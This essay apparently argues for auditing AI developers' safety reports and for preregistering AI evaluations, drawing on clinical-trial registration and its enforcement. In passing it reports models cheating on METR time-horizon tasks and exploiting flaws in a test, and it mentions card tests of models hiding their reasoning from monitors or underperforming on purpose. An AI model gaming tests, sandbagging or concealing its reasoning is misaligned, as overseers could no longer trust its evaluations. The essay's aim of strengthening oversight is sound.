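The most practical second record is the developer's previous card. An auditor lists every safety test in the old card, looks for each one in the new card, and asks the developer about any that are missing. Anthropic is a good subject for this check because it publishes long cards often. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 is dated 28 May, and the card for Opus 5 followed eight weeks later.

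| Test | Opus 4.8 card, May | Opus 5 card, July | Provisional code |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench and OSS-Fuzz (hacking) | Reported | Reported | Reported |
| CyberGym (hacking) | Reported | Dropped because top models get nearly full marks | Declared change |
| Agent Red Teaming benchmark (hidden instructions) | Reported | Retired for the same reason and replaced | Declared change |
| Live bug bounty (hidden instructions) | Results of a one-week bounty | "Still being set up" | Declared change, check again later |
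| Simulated influence campaign | Three runs at each level | Harder version, eight runs at each level | Declared change |
| Monitoring of the model's written reasoning | A section with three tests | No section of that name | Search further |
| Hiding a secret password, and acting very rarely on purpose | One heading each | No such headings | Search further |

Anthropic handled most of these changes well. It had announced a month earlier, in its card for Claude Sonnet 5, that it was retiring the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, and explained that its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. It also ran the new version of the influence campaign test on Opus 4.8, so readers can still compare the models. On a scenario about discouraging voters, Opus 5 scored 23.5 out of 32 and Opus 4.8 scored 21.0.

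In a footnote about the bug bounty, Anthropic makes a new promise to update the section once results for Opus 5 are available. Promises in footnotes are easy to forget, so an auditor should add this one to the list with the date of the card and look for the results in later versions.

The last two rows are the most interesting and the least certain. A model's written reasoning is the text it produces while working towards an answer, and developers hope to catch bad intentions by reading it. In May, Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.8 could control what it wrote there, how well monitors could detect misbehaviour from it, and whether the model was hiding thoughts in some kind of code. The July card's list of contents has no matching section. But Anthropic says in its summary that "unfaithful thinking fell" and that illegible reasoning was more common than in Opus 4.8, so the card still covers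 at least part of the subject under other headings. COMPare's two known errors arose in the same way, so an auditor should search the entire alignment chapter before coding an omission.

Comparing two cards can also reveal a changed threshold or conclusion. In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic printed its old and new thresholds for novel biological and chemical weapons side by side. It had changed the threshold only two days before the card's date, so saying nothing would have looked bad. It argued that the new wording only clarified the old, and that its earlier reasons for thinking a model was below the threshold held under both. In September, it volunteered that it had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing the recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests, which suggests it was not only trying to look good.

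Changes can also be very small. In February 2026, Anthropic corrected how its Opus 4.6 card described a commitment from the Opus 4.5 card, changing "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5 to "all future frontier models". Anthropic says the second wording is the original, and it listed the correction in a public changelog. Still, the extra word excludes any model the company doesn't consider frontier, which is the same gap that left GPT-4.1 without a safety report.

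This method can find a test that disappeared, but not one that never appeared in any card. It may also discourage openness, since a developer that publishes an optional test once will have to explain why if it stops. That is another reason to leave these findings out of the score for kept promises.

### Retired tests and false alarms

Developers will drop many tests for good reasons, and an auditor who treats every dropped test as suspicious will soon lose their cooperation. For example, SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, was for a long time the standard measure of how well AI models write software. In February 2026 OpenAI said that it was no longer useful, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI had found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. It had also examined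 the 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions.

That is at least 82 problems, or about 16% of the set. A model that solved every problem correctly could therefore lose up to 16 points, while one that had memorised the expected answers would not, so scores near the top had become partly a measure of memorisation. A company could in principle call for a test to be retired because its rivals were scoring higher, so it helps that others can examine the claim. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

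Developers did not all stop reporting SWE-bench Verified at the same time. Anthropic still listed it in its May and July cards, months after OpenAI's announcement. An auditor comparing the two companies might see a score in one card and a blank in the other and suspect a problem. One sentence in the card with the blank, linking to the published analysis, would let the auditor code the omission as a declared change. Without it, a reader who doesn't know about the analysis can't tell whether the score is missing because the test was broken or because the result was bad.

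Dropping a dangerous-capability test takes more than one sentence to explain, because near-perfect scores on these tests are bad news. When models resisted almost every attack in the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, Anthropic could no longer measure much with it, but customers had little to fear. When the best models mastered CyberGym, they had become very good at the hacking tasks it contained. Dropping such a test removes an alarming score from the card when that score is highest. An auditor can look up the last published score in the earlier card and print it beside the explanation.

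Anthropic used to rely on a set of tasks to rule out dangerous capability in automated AI research. A model that failed them almost certainly could not speed up research much. Opus 5 beats the thresholds for skilled humans on all but two of the tasks, so passing or failing them no longer settles the question. Anthropic says this openly and still publishes some of the scores for comparison. But its conclusion that the model is below the capability threshold now rests mainly on its staff's experience of working with Opus 5, an index of general capability, and internal measures that it publishes only in part. Anthropic was right to retire the tasks, but the evidence that replaced them is harder for an outsider to check. A developer that retires a dangerous-capability test should therefore also say what its safety conclusion now depends on.

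## Who can make a developer explain a discrepancy

An auditor who finds that a promised test is missing can ask the developer why, but the developer doesn't have to answer. COMPare had the same problem with its letters to journals. Medicine also has a law that requires sponsors to publish trial results and allows fines for those that don't, and it is old enough to judge how well it works. Governments have more recently passed laws on AI safety reports, and the effect of these laws also depends on enforcement.

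### The duty to post trial results

The FDA Amendments Act of 2007, the US law that made trial registration compulsory, also requires sponsors of many trials to post a summary of the results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of completion. A sponsor is the company, university or hospital responsible for a trial. Sponsors can post results without a journal accepting them, so they can't blame a journal if the results are missing.

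The law applies to trials of drugs, biological products and medical devices that the FDA regulates. It exempts phase 1 drug trials (the earliest tests in people) and small feasibility studies of devices, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*. The Good Men Project's *In a Long-Awaited Move, FDA Enforces Trial Result Transparency* cites an estimate that the law covers just under a quarter of all trials.

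The first results under the detailed regulations were due in January 2018. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked all 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had reported results for 2,686 of them (64%), including 1,722 (41%) on time. The odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for companies as for universities and hospitals. Compliance had not improved since July 2018, and DeVito and colleagues thought a lack of enforcement was the likely reason.

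The FDA wasn't publishing compliance figures, so the same Oxford group built a public tracker. On the Bennett Institute's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, anyone can look up how many days overdue a trial's results are and how its sponsor ranks against others. The site also shows the total fines the US government could have imposed and the amount it has claimed. The law sets a deadline and the registry records when each trial ended, so a computer can check for missing results every week, whereas COMPare's auditors spent hours on each trial.

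The law seems to have worked best where sponsors had another reason to cooperate. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* covers trials that companies had used to win approval for psychiatric and neurological drugs. Companies posted results for 10 of the 101 trials that predated the law's requirements and for all 41 that were subject to them. Among trials with disappointing results, 10 of 29 in the earlier group went unpublished, compared with none of 6 in the later group. But six trials is a very small sample, and a company awaiting FDA approval has much more to lose than a university whose trial is already over.

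A trial's posted results may not match its published paper. Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020), in *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, compared posted and published reports of large late-stage trials in leading journals and found at least one discrepancy in 74% of them. But outsiders can now see these discrepancies because both versions are public.

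### How the FDA has enforced the duty

The FDA first sends a preliminary notice asking the sponsor to correct the problem voluntarily. If that fails and the FDA finds a violation, it sends a formal notice of noncompliance, which gives the sponsor 30 days to act. The FDA can then fine the sponsor up to $10,000 for all the violations in a single proceeding, plus up to $10,000 for each further day that the sponsor does nothing. A sponsor that ignored a notice for six months after the deadline could owe about $1.8 million. Officials can also withhold federal grants, according to McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*.

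The FDA has hardly used these powers. *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026) counts 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal ones since 2021. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement table listed the same eight in July 2026, with no fines for any of them. In October the agency wrote to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex Pharma (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). If both letters were formal notices, the total is at least ten. According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, the FDA refused a petition for fines from the campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, citing its discretion, but agreed to publish its preliminary notices.

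In March 2026 the FDA emailed more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials that appeared to lack results, and asked them to comply voluntarily. The FDA (2026) estimated that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had posted no results. An independent tracker's estimate was 21.5%, according to TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* (2026). The two estimates differ partly because it is hard to tell which trials the law covers. TranspariMED, which campaigns for the publication of trial results, says that FDA staff have to search each trial's files to find out, and that this is a main reason for the lack of enforcement.

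Experts disagree about whether reminders are enough. Nicholas DeVito, who led the 2020 study, told reporters that simply notifying sponsors might increase reporting without any threat to sue. Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania wants the FDA to impose fines. Reminders should work well on sponsors that forgot but will do little about those hiding results, so the answer depends on why sponsors fail to report. The FDA's commissioner accused companies of suppressing bad results. Wicks and Clissold, lawyers in this field, say that in their experience the usual causes are missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion over who is responsible.

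Official notices seem to get answers more reliably than letters from researchers, even when the fine behind them is mostly theoretical. The FDA's table has response letters for six of the eight cases, dated about three and a half to ten months after the notice. Those replies were slow and did not necessarily include full results, but journals never published most of COMPare's letters.

### Writing to the developer

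An auditor of AI companies will usually have to start with a public letter. Companies don't have to answer it, but they sometimes do, as Google did when the Midas Project asked about Deep Think.

In the letter, the auditor should ask a question that has a short factual answer. "Did you run BioLP-bench on Grok 4.20, and where is the result?" is better than "Why does your card fall short of your framework?", because a company can answer the second with a paragraph about its commitment to safety. The auditor should publish the question the day the letter is sent, with a deadline for the reply, and then publish whatever reply the company gives or report that it gave none.

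California prohibits large developers from making misleading statements about whether they follow their own frameworks, so a letter may also have some legal effect there. A company that repeats a claim after an auditor has shown it to be wrong would probably find it harder to plead an honest mistake. Unfortunately, this risk also gives its lawyers a reason to recommend not answering.

### What the laws can compel

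Three AI laws give officials some power to demand an explanation. Their maximum fines are very different:

| Law | In force | What the company must disclose | Who enforces it | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US trial results law | Results due since January 2018 | Summary results, to the public | FDA | $10,000 per proceeding, then $10,000 a day |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Framework and a report with each new model, to the public | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
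| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Technical documents, on request; framework and model reports from companies that signed the code of practice | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Much the same as in California | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

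SB 53 (California Business and Professions Code, section 22757.10 onward) is the most useful of these for an outside auditor because its disclosures are public. Its main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with very large amounts of computing power. These developers must publish a framework and follow it. If they materially change it, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days, a requirement similar to CONSORT's rule on declared changes. When they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

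These duties would let someone build a tracker like the Oxford one. A report is due by the day of release, so a website could list every covered release and how many days late each report is. The tracker could not show whether a report was complete, because a summary can leave out individual tests. Developers may also redact a report to protect trade secrets, public safety or cybersecurity. But they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years, so it would still exist for a later investigator to read.

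Because a developer has a duty to follow its framework, a silent change can have legal consequences. But only the attorney general can sue, and he doesn't have to disclose what he decides. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, his office wouldn't tell Nolan whether it was investigating. California could easily improve on this by publishing its preliminary notices, as the FDA does. This would also help the company, since an accusation can otherwise go indefinitely without any official taking it up or dismissing it.

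The fine is small for companies of this size. Gallagher contrasts it with Anthropic's revenue, reportedly near $20 billion a year when she wrote her article. Reuters (August 2026), in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, put it much higher, and at that rate the company takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The fine is also capped for each violation, whereas the FDA's daily fine grows until the sponsor acts and would total more than $1 million after 100 days. A daily fine is therefore better for getting a company to explain a discrepancy.

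The European Commission has much stronger powers. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act, it can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can fine a developer for sending incomplete or misleading information as well as for breaking the underlying rules. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million.

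Companies that sign the EU's code of practice send their framework to the Commission's AI Office, along with a report on each of their most capable models. For each relevant evaluation, the report must include at least five samples of what the model was asked and how it answered, chosen at random, which prevents the developer from picking the most reassuring ones. The office can ask for more samples. The code also requires a changelog that gives the reason for each change to the framework. The AI Office therefore has both documents an auditor needs, the framework and the model report, and it can demand whatever is missing.

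Signatories publish only summaries of these documents, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. An outside auditor who suspects an omission can write to the AI Office, but has no right to a decision. The auditor may get further by taking the evidence to a company that builds products on the developer's model, which has a formal right of complaint under the Act, or to the Act's panel of independent scientists, which can send the Commission an alert. Meta refused to sign the code, so it doesn't have to send the office the reports the code requires, but the Commission can still use its powers under the Act against Meta.

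*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers share their safety test results with governments, independent experts, and other developers that also contribute results. Commercially sensitive details of training would go only to governments. The experts could then notice if a promised test was missing, and rival developers would be well placed to say whether an excuse was plausible. Government officials would still have to decide how to respond.

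New York's law creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (WXXI News, 2026) reports that developers must register from November 2026, two months before the law takes effect. The FDA, by contrast, has for years been unable to say exactly who must submit results to it. With an official list, auditors could at least start from every covered company rather than only those in the news.

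Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. This is the only one of the state requirements that has someone other than the developer or a public official do the checking. How much an audit reveals will depend on which records the auditor can see and whether the findings are published, and a developer that may choose and pay its own auditor will have some influence over both.

### What an auditor with inside access could add

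Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent auditors use confidential information to check developers' safety claims. They argue that public documents can't settle whether a company softened or withheld bad findings, and that developers currently have a good deal of control over the timing, scope and publication of assessments that involve inside access. The auditors would also compare a company's practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice, which is the comparison an outsider tries to make from a system card.

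The paper has 48 authors, including people from METR, Apollo Research and SaferAI, although they did not all endorse every claim. Some work for organisations that already test or insure AI systems and would probably get more work if developers had to hire auditors. That is a reason to look carefully at how auditors would be paid, which Brundage and colleagues themselves call an urgent problem.

They set out four "AI Assurance Levels", which describe how much confidence an audit can support:

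| Level | What the audit can support | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mostly conclusions about a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | Yes; the best of current practice, and recommended as a baseline |
| 2 | A broader view of risks across the company, with more confidential information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
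| 3 | Fewer assumptions and wider coverage than level 2 | Not yet |
| 4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet |

Level 1 would already be useful to an auditor with a list of discrepancies. If a card has no BioLP-bench score, the auditor can ask whether the company ran the test, read the result, and confirm the company's explanation without publishing anything dangerous. But the auditor still depends on the company for most of the answers, and could miss a test that nobody mentions.

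At level 2, the auditor could start looking for tests the company hadn't mentioned. The simplest check is to compare internal documents with public ones. If the memo that recommended a release cites 30 tests and the card covers 22, the auditor asks about the other eight. All eight omissions may have innocent reasons, such as a broken or duplicate test, but the company would have to give those reasons to someone who can check them.

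Another check is to draw test runs at random from the company's logs and look for each one in the card. If a share p of the runs is missing from the card, the chance that n random draws include at least one missing run is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 5% of the runs are missing, an auditor who draws 60 has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing run. If only 1% are missing, the chance with 60 draws falls to 45%, and it takes about 300 draws to reach 95%. An auditor could check 300 runs in a reasonable time if the logs are well kept, since each check only requires searching for one result.

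Random draws from the logs can't reveal tests whose logs were deleted, so the auditor needs a record that the testing team doesn't control. A record of computing use is the obvious candidate, and Brundage and colleagues say auditors should see how a company allocates its computing power. If a company's testing computers were busy for 10,000 hours before a release and the logged tests account for 7,000, the company should be able to explain the other 3,000, much of which would probably be failed runs and debugging. The check is weaker if the company runs its tests on the computers it uses for training. If those computers ran for 10 million hours, 3,000 hours of hidden tests would be 0.03% of the total, and nobody would notice them.

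None of this amounts to level 4. A company determined to deceive could run a test on a rented computer or keep the result out of writing. That matters little for most discrepancies, because forgetting, haste and reluctance to publish an unfavorable number are more common than fraud, and an auditor with access to documents and staff should be able to catch them.

A company can also refuse access to some of its records. When financial auditors can't get enough evidence, they qualify their opinion or decline to give one, and investors treat that as a bad sign. An AI auditor should likewise name the records the company withheld and the promises that could not be checked without them. Recording those promises as broken would be unfair to a company with a good security reason for refusing, but counting them as kept would reward refusal. They belong with the promises that were too vague to code,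 in the category that widens the range of possible results.

Brundage and colleagues want safeguards that stop companies from choosing a lenient auditor, including standard terms of engagement, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They also want a body with government-approved standards to oversee auditors and revoke their accreditation, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for US accounting firms. These arrangements would take years to build, and until then commercial pressure is the most realistic way to make developers explain discrepancies. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits when they buy AI systems and quickly settle insurers' requests about excluding AI risks from cover. A developer that wants a defence contract would then need an audit, much as a drug company needs to satisfy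 a regulator to get approval.

### Whether binding frameworks lead companies to promise less

Gallagher argues that requiring companies by law to follow their own frameworks gives them a reason to write weaker ones. Her main example is the thinner of Anthropic's two documents, written to comply with SB 53. She says an independent audit wouldn't fix this, because Anthropic would probably pass an audit against a document designed to be easy to pass. Her colleague Tyler Johnston similarly complains that SB 53 only requires a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice and be honest about it.

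The argument is plausible, but Gallagher also says that a $1 million fine does little to deter companies worth hundreds of billions. If so, it is odd that they would weaken their promises to avoid it. Most likely they fear other consequences more, such as a public finding that they broke a safety law, or the use of that finding in a private lawsuit. In that case, a larger fine would give companies more reason to keep their promises but also more reason to avoid making any.

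The evidence is thin on both sides. Anthropic and OpenAI both kept their voluntary frameworks after SB 53 took effect, and OpenAI's legal document covers some risks that its voluntary one leaves out. xAI's 50% limit on lying is the clearest case of a specific promise in a legal document. It became binding under SB 53 in January 2026 and disappeared in June. The law allowed xAI to drop the limit by publishing a new framework with its reasons, and an auditor should ask to see those reasons. This suggests that a legal duty to keep promises does little to preserve them when the company can rewrite them, but we don't know how long the limit would have lasted without the law.

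The case for a flexible law is that nobody knows yet what the right tests are. Dean Ball, also an author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, has argued that SB 53's lack of detail is a strength because the technology changes too fast for legislators to set the best standards. He has a point, since a law written in 2024 that named particular benchmarks would now require companies to run several that their models have mastered. Gallagher agrees that legislators shouldn't write the technical standards, but she doesn't want the companies to write them either.

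She proposes an arrangement like the one for US accounting, where a private body of experts writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees it. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have suggested a variant for AI in which the government sets the outcomes and licenses competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them. Those bodies might compete by being lenient, so the government would have to be willing to withdraw a licence.

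A law can let companies choose their tests and still require them to describe those tests precisely. US law lets a trial's sponsor choose the primary outcome, but the sponsor must register it, including the measure and when it will be taken. A plan to study the drug "as appropriate" doesn't comply. A law on AI evaluations could similarly let developers choose and replace their own tests, but require them to name each test and the result that would count as alarming before they run it. Companies would still have some incentive to choose easy tests, but outsiders could see when they did.

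In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, and Gallagher reports that it proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks in their place. If Congress agreed, SB 53's public reports could become voluntary again, and the European Commission might be the only body able to make an American developer explain a discrepancy. The Commission receives most of its evidence in confidence.

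## What a registry of AI safety evaluations would record

If a law required developers to name each test in advance, along with the result that would count as alarming, they would need somewhere to publish those plans. Their current promises are scattered across policies and blog posts and seldom name a test. A registry would fix this, but it would take developers time, so it matters whether registration changes what researchers report, and the best-known evidence on that comes from heart research.

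### Whether registration changes what gets reported

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and the researchers running the later trials had to register a primary outcome in advance. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 published afterwards (8%).

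Kaplan and Irvin suspect that researchers in the earlier period were free to choose a flattering outcome after seeing the results. They point out that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. Without a registered primary outcome, the researchers could have reported those measures as the main result, and the success rate would have looked much as it did in the earlier period.

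Registration may not be the only cause of the drop, because this is a before-and-after comparison and other things changed too. Ordinary care for heart patients improved, so new treatments had less room to do better. The agency may have moved on to harder questions, and journals were adopting CONSORT around the same time. Kaplan and Irvin did rule out two explanations, finding that later trials were no less likely to use a placebo and that industry funding made no difference to the chance of a positive result. Registration probably explains a good part of the drop, but nobody knows how much.

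The evidence from psychology is weaker. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, cites three studies as early signs that researchers who register their plans report smaller effects and more null results. But one of the three, *Preregistration in practice* (Van den Akker et al., 2024), compared 193 registered psychology studies with 193 similar unregistered ones and found neither difference, although the registered studies had larger samples. Psychologists mostly register by choice, and registration may change little if nobody compares the plan with the paper.

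### What existing proposals would fix in advance

*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest proposal for AI. It divides an evaluation into six phases: setting goals, designing the evaluation, writing a project plan, collecting data, analysing the data, and reviewing the conclusions. Evaluators register at the end of the third phase by uploading the plan to a time-stamped repository. The plan covers the purpose of the evaluation, what would count as success, the chosen methods with reasons, and the analysis. Evaluators can make it public or show it only to a review board. At the end of the last phase, they file a final report beside the plan and explain every departure from it.

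Carro and colleagues complain that current system cards barely explain why a developer chose its benchmarks or whether it ran others that it didn't report. Their protocol would help with both, but it lets evaluators run pilot tests after registering and revise the analysis after a first look at the data, as long as they document what they did. A developer could therefore see a bad result, switch to a more favorable analysis, and still comply. It would have to disclose the switch, which is all that CONSORT requires of trialists.

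Vaccaro's stricter template is for researchers who run behavioural experiments on AI agents, for example by having them play economic games. Each run takes seconds and costs pennies, so a researcher can keep adjusting the set-up until the expected result appears.

One study tested AI models for anchoring, the human tendency to drift towards a number one has just seen, to show how much an experiment's set-up affects its result. It combined nine models, three system prompts, three sizes of anchor, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for outliers, giving 2,430 defensible versions of the experiment. On a scale where people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6, some versions gave a score below zero and others a score above 1. A researcher who reported only one version could have concluded that AI models anchor like people, that they don't anchor at all, or that they move away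 from the number.

Vaccaro's template requires researchers to register the exact model version, the settings, the full text of every prompt, the limits on length and retries, the primary outcome, the statistical test, and what they will do when a model refuses to answer. If another AI model grades the answers, they also register the grader's version and instructions. Researchers can still adapt, but only by rules written beforehand. For example, Vaccaro suggests switching to harder questions if accuracy in the pilot exceeds 90%. Researchers must also disclose how many prompts and models they tried before registering, and confirm that they haven't started collecting data.

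*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 52 papers and extracted 730 recommendations on how to evaluate AI. Its framework includes three items that belong in a registry: a design plan written in advance, an analysis plan with checks that outsiders can verify before the run, and a commitment about what the evaluator will report. The paper's online platform collects none of these. It gathers only what is likely to appear in published documents and leaves earlier commitments to separate preregistration systems, because evaluators have tended to ignore forms that ask for more. Even among published results for 5,816 models, 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the score.

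STREAM, the 2025 checklist by McCaslin and colleagues, applies only when the developer writes its report after testing. But one of its questions is about advance registration, and a registry would give developers a place to do that.

None of these proposals quite fits a company testing its own most capable model. Carro and colleagues wrote mainly for small and medium-sized teams and say that uplift studies may need a different protocol, while Vaccaro had academic experiments in mind. Still, together they cover most of what a registry entry needs.

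### A model entry

The entry below is invented. It covers one test of hacking ability by a company about to release a model.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim tested | Without human help, the model breaks into a small simulated company network in fewer than 20% of attempts |
| Model version | The version customers will get, with safeguards off. If the model changes after testing, the developer repeats the whole test and reports both results |
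| Task set | All 12 networks in version 3 of the test suite. The developer names any that fail to run |
| Scoring rule | An attempt succeeds if the model retrieves a hidden file. Getting the file by exploiting a flaw in the test also counts as success. The developer also reports the rate with such attempts counted as failures, and with them left out |
| Effort to draw out capability | Highest reasoning setting, standard hacking tools, up to eight hours per attempt, prompts tuned on four separate practice networks |
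| Threshold | At 20% or more, the developer treats the model as High for hacking under its framework |
| Number of runs | Ten per network, 120 in all. The developer repeats an attempt only after a computer crash, and reports how often this happened |
| Date and place of publication | The system card, on release day. If the developer shelves the model, the registry, within 60 days of the last run |

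The claim must be one that a result could contradict. "We will assess cybersecurity risk" does not qualify, because no score would prove it wrong.

The model field contains a rule for identifying the checkpoint because a developer often doesn't know in advance which one it will release. Carro and colleagues suggest deciding at the start which tests will track progress during development and which the team will save for the finished model. Developers could then test checkpoints as often as they liked and write full entries only for the tests on the finished model.

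A registry would record the scoring rule, which is easy to overlook but can greatly change the result. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated on the tasks, and the estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours depending on how METR counted the cheating. METR warned that the figures were not robust. But a developer free to pick one of them after seeing the results could describe the same model as capable of a day and a half of work or of nearly seven weeks of it.

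The invented test could go the same way. Suppose that the model breaks in honestly 18 times out of 120, cheats 12 times and fails 90 times:

| How the developer counts cheating | Success rate |
|---|---|
| As failure | 18/120 = 15% |
| Left out | 18/108 ≈ 17% |
| As success | 30/120 = 25% |

Only the last rule takes the model past the 20% threshold, and it isn't obvious which rule is right. A model that finds the answer in the test's own files hasn't shown that it can break into a network. But counting the attempt as a failure probably understates its ability, because it might have broken in if the shortcut hadn't been there. The entry uses the most cautious rule. Another developer could reasonably choose differently, provided that it chose before it knew which rules would keep the model under the threshold.

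The number of runs matters most when a model is close to the threshold. Say that the model's true success rate is 25%, so it should be rated High. If the developer makes only 20 attempts, there is a 23% chance that the measured rate falls below 20% and the model passes as safe. With 120 attempts the chance is about 8%. If the developer could run the 20-attempt test three times and publish the best result, the chance would be 53%. (These figures treat the attempts as independent. Attempts on the same network will tend to succeed or fail together, so the real chances of error are somewhat higher for a given number of attempts.)

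The effort field should set the minimum effort a developer puts into drawing out the model's abilities. A developer that finds a better method halfway through testing should use it and report both sets of results. Holding the team to the weaker planned method would defeat the purpose of the test.

The publication rule covers shelved models, which otherwise have no system card. The registry would receive a result, or show that one was overdue, whether or not the developer released the model.

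### A safety evaluation that was registered

Registered safety evaluations are rare, but *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) describes one in detail. Gringras tested whether a model's safety scores hold when it works inside a scaffold, software that organises how the model tackles a task. He gave six models questions from four benchmarks, covering bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and the refusal of harmless requests. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. One scaffold let it reason in steps and use simple tools, another had a second copy of the model criticise its draft, and a third, called map-reduce, split the question into parts and combined the answers.

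Before collecting data, he registered his plan on the Open Science Framework, a public repository for research. The plan fixed four hypotheses, the main statistical model, the scoring rules, and the reasons for excluding data. It also stated that he would treat a scaffold as equivalent to asking the model directly if the two were within two percentage points of each other.

The step-by-step and critic scaffolds each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points. With 60,112 scored answers, even this tiny drop was statistically significant, so without the margin he could have presented it as a danger or dismissed it as trivial. Map-reduce lowered the score by 7.3 points, well outside the margin, but its effect varied widely between models. On the sycophancy questions, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

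Gringras departed from his plan several times and says so:

| What he registered | What he did |
|---|---|
| 500 questions on sycophancy | Realised that they tested factual knowledge about AI, registered replacements in an addendum, and kept the originals as a control |
| Five models | Added a sixth, Mistral Large 2 |
| A mixed-effects statistical model | Used a logistic regression that allows for repeated use of the same questions |
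| Limits on the length of answers | Did not keep to them |
| A follow-up study on fresh questions | Reused 600 questions from the main study and did not run the planned statistical tests |

COMPare would probably have accepted most of these as declared changes. The mistake about sycophancy is the most instructive. No registry could have stopped him from choosing the wrong questions. But because the original plan is public, he could hardly have replaced the questions without saying why, and readers can judge whether the reason was good.

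He also excluded 2,000 answers because they came from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro, the model he was supposed to be testing. If readers didn't know which model he meant to test, this correction would look like a researcher discarding a large batch of data on one company's model.

Gringras does not clearly separate planned from unplanned findings in his abstract. He writes that he preregistered the experiment, then leads with the finding that switching between multiple-choice and open-ended questions changes safety scores by about 5 to 20 points. That finding comes from an extra experiment, which he designed after the main results made him suspicious of the question format. He fixed the design before collecting the new data and calls the experiment exploratory in the body of the paper, but someone who reads only the abstract would assume he had planned it from the beginning.

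He also tried a different scoring rule. His registered method for questions about refusals was to have another AI model judge the answers. When he used a simple keyword search for refusals instead, four of five exploratory findings changed, and some reversed. A developer that hadn't registered a rule could have chosen between the two after seeing both sets of results.

Gringras was testing other people's models, so he had less reason than a developer to hide a bad result. However, he built his software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the six models he tested, and he warns readers about the possible bias. His paper shows that registering a large safety evaluation is practical, but not how a company would behave when its own release depended on the outcome.

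### Sealed registration

Some plans, such as those for bioweapons evaluations, would be too dangerous to publish. A developer can still prove that it wrote such a plan by a certain date, using the same kind of hash that shows whether a saved policy page has changed.

The developer writes the full plan in a file and adds a long random string of characters. It runs the file through a standard hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any text into 64 characters. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the plan from the hash or to write a different plan with the same hash. The developer publishes the hash in the registry, which dates it. When the developer publishes the plan and the random string months later, anyone can compute the hash again. If it matches, the plan is the one the developer had on the registered date.

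A long random string prevents guessing by making the number of possibilities far too large to search. Without it, an outsider could uncover a sealed sentence such as "The threshold is 20%" by hashing the same sentence with every number from 1 to 100 and seeing which one matched.

Only part of the plan needs sealing. In the invented entry, the developer could publish the model rule, threshold and number of runs in plain text and seal only the task set. If the tasks will never be safe to publish, the developer could show them to a government institute or an auditor, who would confirm that they matched the sealed version.

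A matching hash proves less than it seems to:

- The developer may have run the test before it sealed the plan.
- It may have sealed five plans with five different thresholds and opened the one that suited the result.
- It may never open the plan at all.
- The hash says nothing about whether the developer followed the plan.

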